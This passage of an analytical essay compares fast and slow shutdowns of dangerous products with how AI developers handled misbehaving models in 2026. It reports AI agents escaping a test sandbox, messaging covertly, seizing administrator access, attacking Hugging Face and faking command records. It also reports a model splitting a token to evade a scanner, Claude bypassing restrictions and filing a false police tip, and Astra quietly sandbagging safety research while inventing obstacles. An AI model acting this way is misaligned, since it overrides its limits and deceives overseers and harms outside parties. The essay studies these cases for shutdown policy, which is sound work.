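Countries also reached different decisions. Only 43 of the medicines were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 were withdrawn in just one country. This may be partly because some countries never sold the medicine, but regulators can also disagree about how much proof they need, as they did over the 737 MAX.

### How AI differs from these products

In most of these cases the harm came in separate incidents, so each crash or injured patient gave people more evidence while they could still prevent the next one. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX because it had two flights to compare. If an AI system caused a sudden catastrophe, there might be no second event to learn from. But an AI system that visibly attacked a hospital or a bank could provoke a much faster response than a small increase in car accidents, which is easy to miss without careful statistics.

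None of these products was trying to stay in use. MCAS could override a pilot, but it could not detect the FAA's investigation, and people concealed the faults at GM and the Post Office. A misaligned AI system might hide its own faults, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to do by faking records of their commands. That would make a long delay more likely.

Carrying out a shutdown may be easier with AI, however. GM had to reach car owners across the country and replace a part in each car. A developer that runs a model only on its own machines can withdraw it from every customer in minutes. Some of GM's ten-month delay at the end may therefore have no equivalent in AI. But GM spent the nine years before that judging the problem and deciding what to do, and a quicker way to withdraw the product would not have shortened that time.

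Partial measures could also keep a dangerous AI system running. The FAA's directive gave the agency's leaders a reason to keep the 737 MAX flying, and GM's advice about key chains let the company treat the stalling as something drivers could manage. Both measures relied on pilots or drivers to compensate for the fault. An AI developer that tells customers to supervise an agent more closely is doing the same, and it should find out how often customers catch the agent's mistakes before relying on them.

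Hindsight also makes these warnings look clearer than they were. Investigators searched the files already knowing which fault had killed people, but the engineers had seen it among many other complaints, most of them probably minor. The analyses DeFazio mentioned, which predicted up to 10 fatal accidents for other aircraft, attracted far less attention.

The medicines are a less dramatic sample but still a selective one. Onakpoya and colleagues counted only products that were eventually withdrawn, which leaves out harmful medicines still on sale and false alarms that regulators rightly dismissed. Fewer than 2 percent of the new drugs that the US regulator approved between 1950 and 2011 were later withdrawn. A company that stops a dangerous product before it hurts many people rarely faces a public inquiry, so prompt stops are much easier to overlook than failures like these.

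## Valuable systems that were stopped quickly

Some quick stops did leave a detailed public record, usually because they disrupted so many people. On 11 September 2001, American air traffic controllers cleared the country's airspace in under three hours. In May 2021, a company shut down a pipeline that carried nearly half of the East Coast's fuel about 70 minutes after finding a ransom note. California took three weeks to suspend the robotaxi company Cruise in October 2023, which was slower but still quick compared with the decade GM took.

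### The closing of American airspace in 2001

The FAA, which later hesitated over the 737 MAX, also runs American air traffic control. The times below come from the 9/11 Commission's official inquiry and from *Shutting Down the Sky* (Dwyre, 2021), which is based on the FAA's records.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:46 | A hijacked airliner hits the World Trade Center |
| 9:03 | Another hits the second tower |
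| About 9:05 | Controllers in Boston and New York stop traffic in their own regions |
| 9:25 | The FAA's Command Center in Virginia bans take-offs nationwide |
| 9:37 | A third airliner hits the Pentagon |
| 9:42 | The Command Center hears of this and orders every aircraft to land at the nearest airport |
| 12:16 | The last commercial and private flights are down |

About 4,500 aircraft landed without incident, or roughly one every two seconds.

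Ben Sliney, the Command Center's national operations manager, gave both national orders, to ban take-offs and to land all aircraft, on his first day in the job. The Command Center banned take-offs while executives at FAA headquarters were still discussing it. Sliney told a hearing of the 9/11 Commission (2004) that he believed he had the authority because he was responsible for the safe operation of the airspace. He considered the national ban "just a natural extension" of the smaller stops that controllers often ordered. The order to land all aircraft had no precedent, and he credited it to the supervisors and specialists advising him.

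Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the grounding, but nobody had to persuade a reluctant superior. In *Statement of Secretary of Transportation Norman Y. Mineta*, issued that evening, Mineta (2001) said that he had ordered the FAA to ground commercial traffic. The trade publication AIN (2007) also attributes the ban on take-offs to Mineta and the FAA's administrator, Jane Garvey. Monte Belger, then the agency's acting deputy administrator, testified that officials at the Department of Transportation were reaching the same conclusion at the same time, and that Sliney had the authority to act.

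Another decision that morning went much worse. At about 9:36, controllers in Cleveland asked the Command Center whether anyone had requested fighters to intercept United 93, the fourth hijacked airliner. The Command Center replied that people well above them had to decide. At 9:49 it told headquarters that somebody would probably have to decide within ten minutes, and was told that everybody had just left the room. United 93 crashed at 10:03. Headquarters never asked for military help, though fighters might not have arrived in time anyway. Within the same hour, the same agency took an unprecedented step that the people watching the traffic could order themselves, whereas requesting fighters required a decision from further up.

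The evidence was alarming but confused. The FAA told the military that American 11 was still flying towards Washington, although it had been the first to crash, and controllers wrongly suspected that a Delta flight had been hijacked too. Nobody knew how many hijackers were left. The shutdown probably prevented none of the crashes, because all four hijacked aircraft had taken off before the national ban and hijackers had control of the last one before the order to land. It was still a sensible decision given what people knew. Sliney testified that nobody had criticised him directly and that the decision had neither helped nor hurt his career.

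Airlines lost money because of a decision they had not made. GAO's *Financial Management* (2001), an assessment by Congress's auditors, estimated passenger airlines' losses from 11 to 14 September at $988 million. The industry's figure, which included cargo, was $1.32 billion. Within two weeks Congress had provided $5 billion to compensate the airlines for these losses and for some of the much larger ones that followed as passengers stayed away.

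Restarting flights took far longer than stopping them. Mineta at first expected the closure to last until at least the next afternoon. When that time came, the government allowed only the flights that the attacks had interrupted (PBS NewsHour's *Limited Flights Resume* (2001)). Other airports could reopen from 13 September, one at a time, once they had met new security rules (the Department of Transportation's *Transportation Dept. Press Release on Air Travel* (2001)). Washington's National Airport, a few miles from the White House, did not reopen until October, and then with only limited service (PBS NewsHour's *National Airport to Reopen Thursday* (2001)).

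### Colonial Pipeline

Colonial Pipeline carries about 100 million gallons of fuel a day from refineries on the Gulf Coast as far as New York Harbor. Just before 5:00 a.m. on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on the company's office network. A criminal group called DarkSide had encrypted Colonial's files and wanted payment for the key. The employee told the control room supervisor, who ordered a shutdown. Staff began it at about 5:55 and had confirmed by 6:10 that all 5,500 miles of pipeline had stopped, according to *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021), the chief executive's statement to Congress.

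The supervisor did not need permission from Colonial's chief executive, Joseph Blount, to shut down the pipeline, because everyone at the company has stop-work authority, including operators in the field. Blount himself later decided to pay a ransom of about $4.4 million, most of which the Justice Department recovered.

When the supervisor gave the order, nobody had evidence that the attackers had reached the separate network that controls the pipeline, but nobody could rule it out. A month later, Blount told senators that the shutdown was worth it if there was even a "one percent chance" that the attackers had reached that network. The hearing transcript, *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2022), also records that investigators had still found no sign of an intrusion there.

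Under the stopping rule, acting on Blount's 1 percent chance is worthwhile only if the harm prevented is at least a hundred times the harm done by stopping. The pipeline was down for more than five days, so a compromised control network would have had to do as much harm as a shutdown of about 500 days. That is possible, since attackers who controlled the pressure in a fuel pipeline might cause an explosion. But the supervisor did not know how long the stop would last, and surely didn't make this calculation before stopping the pipeline. Colonial also needed some of the encrypted office systems to run the pipeline normally, so it may not have been able to carry on as usual for long.

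The pipeline supplied about 45 percent of the East Coast's fuel, and the shutdown set off panic buying. One senator said that nearly 16,000 filling stations had run out. Blount described people fighting in queues and filling garbage bags with petrol. Colonial ran a few sections by hand, relying partly on older workers who remembered how, but judged that repairing its computers would be quicker than running the whole system that way. It kept the pipeline under pressure so it could restart sooner, checked its systems for malicious software, and had staff drive over 29,000 miles to look for physical damage. The lines began returning to service on the evening of 12 May.

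### Cruise's driverless cars

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

Cruise had the evidence first. Cruise and its owner, GM, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm's report found that Cruise's leaders and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the next morning (Cruise, 2024). At a meeting that day, safety and engineering staff asked whether to ground the fleet, and the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer said no.

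The regulator, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), knew less. It wrote in its suspension order (California DMV, 2023) that the video Cruise showed it on 3 October ended when the car first stopped. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably played or tried to play the full video, but that a poor internet connection had interfered and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 11 days after receiving the video and 22 days after the accident.

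Two days later Cruise halted its driverless cars in the rest of the country as well. Its leaders knew hardly any more about the car's behaviour on 26 October than they had on 3 October, but in the meantime a regulator had declared the cars unsafe and the company untrustworthy. It is harder to tell what GM wanted because, as the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith pointed out, the Quinn Emanuel report doesn't cover GM's internal discussions (Smith (2024)).

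The suspension had no set length. According to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver, but it had to satisfy the department that it had met certain conditions before its permits would be reinstated. Vogt resigned in November. Cruise resumed some supervised testing in other states in 2024 but never again offered driverless rides to the public, and that December GM stopped funding its robotaxi programme. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. Cruise's main rival, Waymo, kept its cars running in San Francisco throughout.

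An executive could learn from this that a temporary stop may end a product permanently. But the DMV suspended Cruise partly for misrepresenting safety information. If Cruise had grounded its own cars on 3 October and explained why, the stop might have been much shorter.

### Fast and slow stops compared

The table lists these cases alongside the slow ones, with the regulator counted as the decision-maker for Cruise and for the 737 MAX after its first crash.

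| System | Visible cause | Single authority | Cost fell on decision-maker | Expected length of stop | Fallback | Rivals carried on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US airspace | Yes | Yes | No | Days | Roads and railways, for some trips | No |
| Colonial | Partly | Yes | Partly | Unknown | Very little | Yes, with too little capacity |
| Cruise | Yes, on the full video | Yes | No | Open-ended | Taxis and Waymo | Yes |
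| 737 MAX | Partly | Yes | No | Months | Other aircraft, in part | Yes |
| GM switch | No | No | Yes | Months of repairs | A stronger switch | Yes |
| Horizon prosecutions | No | Yes | Yes | Permanent | Other evidence | No rivals |

Of the factors compared in these cases, a visible cause is the most closely associated with a fast stop. It also helps if someone other than the decision-maker bears most of the cost. In every fast case, one person or body could order the stop alone, but that was also true of two slow cases. Having a fallback seems to have mattered surprisingly little. Colonial stopped its pipeline within 70 minutes with almost no fallback, and GM took years to recall its cars even though a better switch was available.

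The FAA appears in both halves of the table. It closed the whole airspace within an hour of the first crash in 2001, but let one type of aircraft keep flying for more than four months after its first crash in 2018. General timidity or recklessness would not explain both decisions. The danger in 2001 was visible on television, while in 2018 officials had to infer it from one accident and a calculation.

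However, six cases cannot show which of these features caused a fast stop. If none of the six features had any effect, and a coin toss decided whether each was present in each case, there would still be about an even chance that at least one feature matched the outcome in five or more cases. The features tend to occur together, since a sudden attack is usually both visible and expected to end soon. Hindsight may also have influenced the entries under visible cause.

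New explanations are also easy to find afterwards. For example, people may stop a system more readily when they don't have to question their own decisions or admit fault. In 2001 and at Colonial, people stopped a system because outsiders had attacked it. To stop the 737 MAX, the FAA would have had to question an aircraft it had approved. GM, the Post Office and Cruise's leaders would have had to admit faults of their own, and Cruise's leaders refused to ground the cars until the regulator had acted. This explanation fits all six cases better than any column in the table. It may well be important, but a seventh explanation chosen to fit six known outcomes deserves little confidence until somebody tests it on other cases.

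A better test would start from warnings and record what people did after each one, including cases where they did nothing and no harm followed. The study of unstable landings came close, because it counted every unstable approach, whether or not the aircraft crashed. Nobody has assembled a comparable record for large industrial shutdowns.

### Which cases a dangerous AI would resemble

There is a good argument that a dangerous AI would be stopped quickly. If an agent broke into a hospital's computers or began copying itself onto other companies' machines, it would look like a hacker, and security staff are used to cutting off hackers before they understand the attack. Blount's reasoning would apply almost unchanged. Colonial did not know where the attack had come from or how far it had spread, so stopping everything was the surest response. A developer running a model on its own machines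 could shut it down at least as fast as Colonial stopped its pipeline, and customers could often fall back on an older model. If the developer refused, a government might step in, as the US government did with two Anthropic models in June 2026.

The counterargument is that the system would be the developer's own product. The developer's executives would be in the position of Cruise's leaders, with damaging evidence that outsiders hadn't yet seen and a rival ready to take their customers. Their evidence would often be less vivid than a video, such as a failed test or an odd pattern in the logs. They might also not know when they could safely restart the system. Airports could reopen once they had met new security rules, and Colonial could restart once it had checked its systems. A developer may have no test that would show a misaligned model to be safe again, particularly if the model can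 recognise tests. The stop is therefore likely to be open-ended, which is the kind executives have the most reason to resist.

The argument that applies depends mainly on how the danger first appears. A sudden attack would probably bring a fast stop, but possibly not an early one. On September 11, the order to land came after three of the four hijacked airliners had crashed. The early signs, when stopping would prevent the most harm, look more like engines that sometimes stall or accounts that don't quite balance. The same incident can also look different from each side. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face had to expel an intruder, while OpenAI had to judge its own research.

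A developer could reduce this difference by treating its own model's unauthorised actions like a stranger's. If an agent used a password that nobody had given it, security staff could cut it off at once and work out afterwards whether the cause was a hacker, a bug or a misaligned model.

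## What AI developers did when their own models misbehaved

OpenAI's staff saw agents getting around their restrictions more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on the incident and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Together they show what people noticed and decided, and when.

### Warnings before the attack

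In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in the shared package store. By 26 May, some were using the store to reach the internet, which their tasks did not allow. An internal team noticed both the notes and the internet access around the same time, but the agents carried on into June.

On 27 June a security tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, the hacking test, and found that agents were using the package store as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test. Signs of hacking may have looked normal to the staff because ExploitGym asks agents to hack, but OpenAI's own network was not among the test's targets. Investigators later found that agents had obtained administrator privileges over the package store on 26 June.

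Late on 4 July the agents used the store so heavily that it failed. The next day responders found an unauthorised user and scripts that could run commands. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used to gain administrator powers, and built a new store. The leaders handling the incident did not realise how important the message board was, even though other staff had seen it in May and June. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

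The repair held for less than two days. Staff had closed the route they knew about, then restarted the tests with the same research model, which looked for another route. Rebuilding the store had also erased the agents' first message board as a side effect. Just after midnight on 8 July (UTC), agents reached an outside website through the new store, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. On 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

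In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI writes that it at first saw the attack mainly as a security issue. That view may explain the decisions of early July. After a break-in, a security team repairs the damage and blocks the way in, and it can usually assume that its own organization won't give the attacker access again.

Pressure to release models may also have played a part. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report about two employees who emailed top executives months before the incident because they were worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. Although a test earns no money itself, stopping one can lose a company money if it delays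 a product.

OpenAI's two accounts, published on the same day, differ slightly in how much blame the company accepts. The technical report concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the shorter post says they "should" have. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* is harsher, saying the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

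### Stopping the tests and the prototype

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected.

On 19 July another security alert led OpenAI's staff back to ExploitGym, and they began stopping the runs that day, before they knew that the agents had attacked Hugging Face. They learned this on 20 July, when Hugging Face recognised stolen credentials that OpenAI had found. OpenAI then blocked the test from running at all.

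By the time of the stop, the attack had been over for about a week. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July, but could not find out why. The later stop was still useful because agents had gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters on 19 July.

Shutting down the research model took longer than stopping the test. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work using its family of models and locked away the weights. On 25 July OpenAI ended all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) told the public that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, which it described as a prototype it had never meant to release. On 29 July staff found another version from the same family and shut it down too.

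It therefore took ten days after the alert to reach the last known copy of a model that only a few employees used. Newman had guessed in 2023 that AI companies were running experimental copies nobody had catalogued. OpenAI is now building tools to find and halt tests across the company.

Almost everything known about these decisions comes from OpenAI. The security company CrowdStrike checked key findings, but OpenAI had hired it through its lawyers. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues, for Redwood Research and the AI testing organisation METR, covered only the agents' behaviour, not OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. The three investigators also did not see the technical report before it came out. They therefore made no finding on whether OpenAI should have stopped sooner. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, according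 to The Decoder.

### GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on sale

GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack. OpenAI had opened it to users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex on 9 July, as reported in Android Authority's *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here, with a trio of options* (2026). That was two days before agents broke into Hugging Face's servers.

The model stayed in service. OpenAI's technical report says the incident did not affect the availability of its products and describes GPT-5.6 as commercially available. The page that offers it to software developers, *GPT-5.6 Sol Model*, was still online on 22 August.

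Sol played a small part in the attack. One of its agents ran code on a Hugging Face server using a method that another agent had discovered. A second Sol agent copied some rows from a private dataset into a public one. The research prototype carried out most of the rest of the attack.

OpenAI's main reason for treating the product differently is that customers get Sol with safeguards that the testers had switched off. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises computer systems while attempting ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT. OpenAI also replayed some of the agents' actions to the automatic reviewer it offers Codex users, and the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

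These results are encouraging, but OpenAI describes some of them as preliminary, and it designed the test after learning what had gone wrong. The hundredfold improvement may not carry over to problems that nobody has seen yet. Customers also use Sol far more than researchers do. If they gave it a hundred times as many tasks that tempted it to break in, there would be as many break-ins as before. Most customers' tasks are nothing like ExploitGym, though, so the real number of break-ins is probably much lower.

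### Who may stop a run now

OpenAI promised to "clarify decision rights" for incidents involving a misaligned model, including who may pause or end an activity, isolate a system, order other containment measures, notify the people affected and approve a restart. It also promised to define which kinds of behaviour staff must report upwards, how severe each one is and which teams must respond. Its August documents list these decisions but do not name the people who will make them.

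Monitoring software reads the models' reasoning and actions, and is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If the teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

Under this rule, the on-call staff of 27 June would have had to prove the agents were harmless to keep the test running. The engineers at Thiokol faced the opposite burden before the *Challenger* launch, when they were expected to prove that launching was unsafe. OpenAI is also working on a system that ends a test automatically if nobody answers the page, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems.

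OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. It claims that the new system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but engineers had tuned the monitors using what they learned from the attack. An earlier page would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and the test kept running after the alert on 27 June.

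Staff also have to believe they can safely order a stop. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in October three former employees published a letter responding to allegations about their dismissal. They had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI replied with an internal memo and a public statement. The dispute does not establish that OpenAI punished anyone for raising safety concerns, but an engineer on night duty might still suspect that it did.

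### An earlier pause that worked

OpenAI had stopped one misbehaving model before the attack. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and OpenAI let a limited number of staff use it.

In one case, the model's instructions were to post some results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its restricted environment, then posted the results on the public site GitHub. In another, a scanner blocked the model from using a password-like token, so it split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them later. It openly explained that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

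OpenAI withdrew staff access to the model because of incidents like these. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews a whole session and can pause it. It then restored limited access. In its post of 20 July, OpenAI said the restart had happened several weeks earlier, so the pause was probably over by the end of June. It reported no serious attempts to get round the safeguards after the restart.

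This is a good example of stopping a model on limited evidence, fixing it and restarting carefully. However, OpenAI could not undo some of the effects. It quickly closed the GitHub post, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work.

The people running ExploitGym did not learn the lesson either. OpenAI left the new safeguards off there to measure the models' full hacking ability. That is a reasonable aim for a test, but it left only the test environment's containment to protect everybody else from the agents. The earlier model's behavior had just shown that a persistent model could escape such containment.

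### The delay of Astra

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it was slowing the release of Astra, its next major model, because of the model's hacking ability. It thought Astra might reach the "critical" level in its Preparedness Framework, at which it had promised to pause development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the White House about the delay voluntarily. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused only parts of the work and intended from the start to release the model eventually.

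Astra itself had not attacked Hugging Face, but on 19 July another model from the same family had used material left by earlier agents to regain administrator access to OpenAI's package store.

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a broader slowdown. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model earns rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI's largest planned run was on hold, and still was on 26 August. Many Astra training and testing jobs were also waiting for more secure environments. OpenAI said this had caused "great cost and delays", but gave no figure.

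Fortune (2026) calls this the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack, although it had made them more urgent. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) links the safeguards more closely to the attack. Either way, OpenAI accepted a delay to products it expected to sell, which is evidence against the view that developers will pause only work that earns them nothing.

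In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that the model did meet the critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards before release. It released Astra two days later, only 27 days after announcing the delay (*Safety overview*, 2026). OpenAI had not given a release date before the announcement, so the true delay could have been shorter or longer.

Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026) reports that selected organisations got Astra first, with paying customers due to follow within days. Only a small group of trusted testers were to get its strongest hacking abilities. OpenAI therefore kept its promise to pause, then relied on partial measures to end the pause. Whether it ended the pause too early depends on how good those measures are, which OpenAI judged itself while it had a product to sell.

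### Anthropic's tests

In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Anthropic stopped testing its models on cybersecurity problems. But in August it argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios reported that both companies were slowing or staging some of their work, but that neither was stopping.

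In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

In one of the incidents, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. Police objected less to the tip than to the two months Anthropic took to find and report it (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, 2026).

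Cutting off the internet is a sensible response. The tests can continue, and a model with no connection cannot contact the police. But the tests become less realistic, so they may miss behaviour that appears only when a model can use real websites. Cutting off access in tests also does nothing about the same behaviour in products, where customers often want Claude to use the internet. Anthropic's report covered internal use as well as evaluations, but the suspension of internet access applied only to the evaluations.

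### When Astra worked less hard on safety

A harder case for any shutdown policy appeared after GPT-6 Astra was on sale. On 4 November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that the model did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 16 percent of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as research into making models more capable, but about 10 percent when OpenAI called it safety research. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

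The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. Some tasks involved teaching models to evade monitors, for instance, and OpenAI accepts that openly refusing many of the tasks would arguably have been right. But Astra did not refuse, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed what it was doing. The gap had grown during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI could not find the exact cause.

No outside company lost data, and a customer who used Astra to write emails would never have noticed the misbehaviour. It is close to the kind that Shlegeris found hardest to reason about, in which a model does slightly worse work across many tasks. It could also weaken OpenAI's other protections, since the company expects AI models to do most of its security work soon.

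It is unclear whether OpenAI restricted Astra's use in safety research afterwards. In mid-November the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked second among all models. Replacing a model with a newer version is routine, and would solve the problem only if the new version did not have the same problem.

### Do developers spare their products?

The table lists the main responses in 2026. "Sales at stake" means revenue the developer would lose or delay by stopping. The companies gave no figures for this revenue.

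| Problem | What the developer did | Kind of response | Duration | Sales at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model evaded restrictions | Withdrew staff access, then restored it with monitoring | Pause | Probably over by the end of June | None yet |
| ExploitGym alert, 27 June | Kept the test running | None | None | None directly |
| Package store compromised, 5 July | Repaired it and restarted the tests | Pause and patch | About two days | None directly |
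| New alert, 19 July | Ended ExploitGym runs | Stop | Still off in late August | None directly |
| Prototype led the attack | Shut it down and locked away its weights | Stop | Indefinite | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol joined the attack | Kept selling it with its usual safeguards | None for the product | None | All sales of the model |
| Risks in training new models | Paused reinforcement learning | Pause | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Delayed sales |
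| Astra's hacking ability | Delayed release and added safeguards | Pause, then partial measures | 27 days from announcement to release | Delayed sales |
| Claude hacked real systems in tests | Stopped cybersecurity tests | Pause | Unclear | None directly |
| Claude acted on real websites | Cut internet access in evaluations | Partial measure | Unclear | None directly |
| Astra underperformed on safety research | Published the finding | None known | None | All sales of the model |

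Neither company withdrew a product in any of these cases, which fits the suspicion that developers will stop tests and prototypes but not anything customers pay for. The idea that they stop tests readily fits less well. OpenAI let its agents continue after the sightings in May and the alert in June, and restarted them two days after the compromise in July. Although stopping the test lost it no sales, OpenAI did not stop it properly until 19 July.

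OpenAI's decisions about GPT-5.6 Sol come closest to a fair comparison because they concerned the same model. OpenAI stopped Sol's ExploitGym runs but left Sol in ChatGPT. The two settings differed in both revenue and safeguards, so it is impossible to tell from this comparison whether the motive was commercial or a judgement about safety. A better test would be a serious incident involving a product with all its safeguards on. Astra's underperformance was a mild incident of this kind, and OpenAI's known response was to publish its findings.

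Astra's delay falls between the two. OpenAI gave up nearly a month of possible sales, but nobody was using the model yet, so no customers had built software on it, grown fond of it or forgotten how to work without it. Delaying a release avoids most of the problems that arise once customers depend on a model, so it is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would withdraw the same model a year later.

There is a good case that the partial measures were proportionate if the safeguards on Sol really do cut the danger a hundredfold. In the earlier example with invented numbers, running a suspect model without a patch had an expected loss of $200 billion. A $5 billion patch that removed 99 percent of the risk would bring the total down to $7 billion, compared with $90 billion for a shutdown. Withdrawing the model would therefore cost far more and prevent little additional harm. Customers might also move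 to a rival's model that was no safer.

The case for safeguards over a shutdown depends on the safeguards covering most of the danger. If they removed 99 percent of half the risk and none of the other half, the total would be $106 billion, and a shutdown would be the better choice. OpenAI can measure only the risks it knows about. In early July its staff also thought they had a proportionate fix, but the agents were back on the internet within a day of the restart.

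## The American order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic kept selling their products when their models misbehaved in 2026, but in June the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for a different reason. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's most powerful models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. The public got Fable back on 1 July.

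### From launch to shutdown in three days

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic released both on 9 June. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work. Anthropic built Fable 5, with much stronger safeguards, for everyone else.

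The government already distrusted Anthropic, which it had banned from federal agencies in February. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had since given officials a list of 111 organisations that would get access to Mythos, then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Officials told Axios for *They screwed us* that they had already threatened Anthropic with export controls over this a couple of weeks before the order.

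The warning about Fable came from Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models and, according to GeekWire, has invested $13 billion in the company. Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards, and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about something else. They sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models, Herrera and Nolan report. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) found conflicting accounts of whether the government had asked Amazon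 to test the model.

*The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) describes a frantic effort to get the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Dario Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing it, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision", according to a reprint of the article, *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). At 1 p.m. on Friday the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. A source at the company told Axios that officials mentioned a "national security threat" without giving details. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the models were offline by about 10 p.m., roughly a day after Jassy's call.

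Anthropic therefore stopped only when officials ordered it to, not when they asked. An executive who knows only the name of a threat can't estimate how likely it is, and a source close to the company denied that it had refused to fix the problem. But a short pause would have caused little disruption, because the product was three days old and customers could go back to the previous model. If a developer known for its caution won't pause when pausing is this easy, others probably won't pause a product their customers depend on.

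### What the jailbreak showed

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit one. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason for "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It argued that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models, since nobody knows how to make a model impossible to jailbreak.

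Anthropic then gave the same tasks to older and weaker models. Several of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's least capable. If that is right, the demonstration would have looked alarming with almost any model, so it gave officials little reason to single out Fable. Withdrawing Fable would also have prevented little, because anyone who wanted this kind of help could get it elsewhere.

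Officials saw it differently. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A White House official said they had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also said the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, S&P Global (2026) reported.

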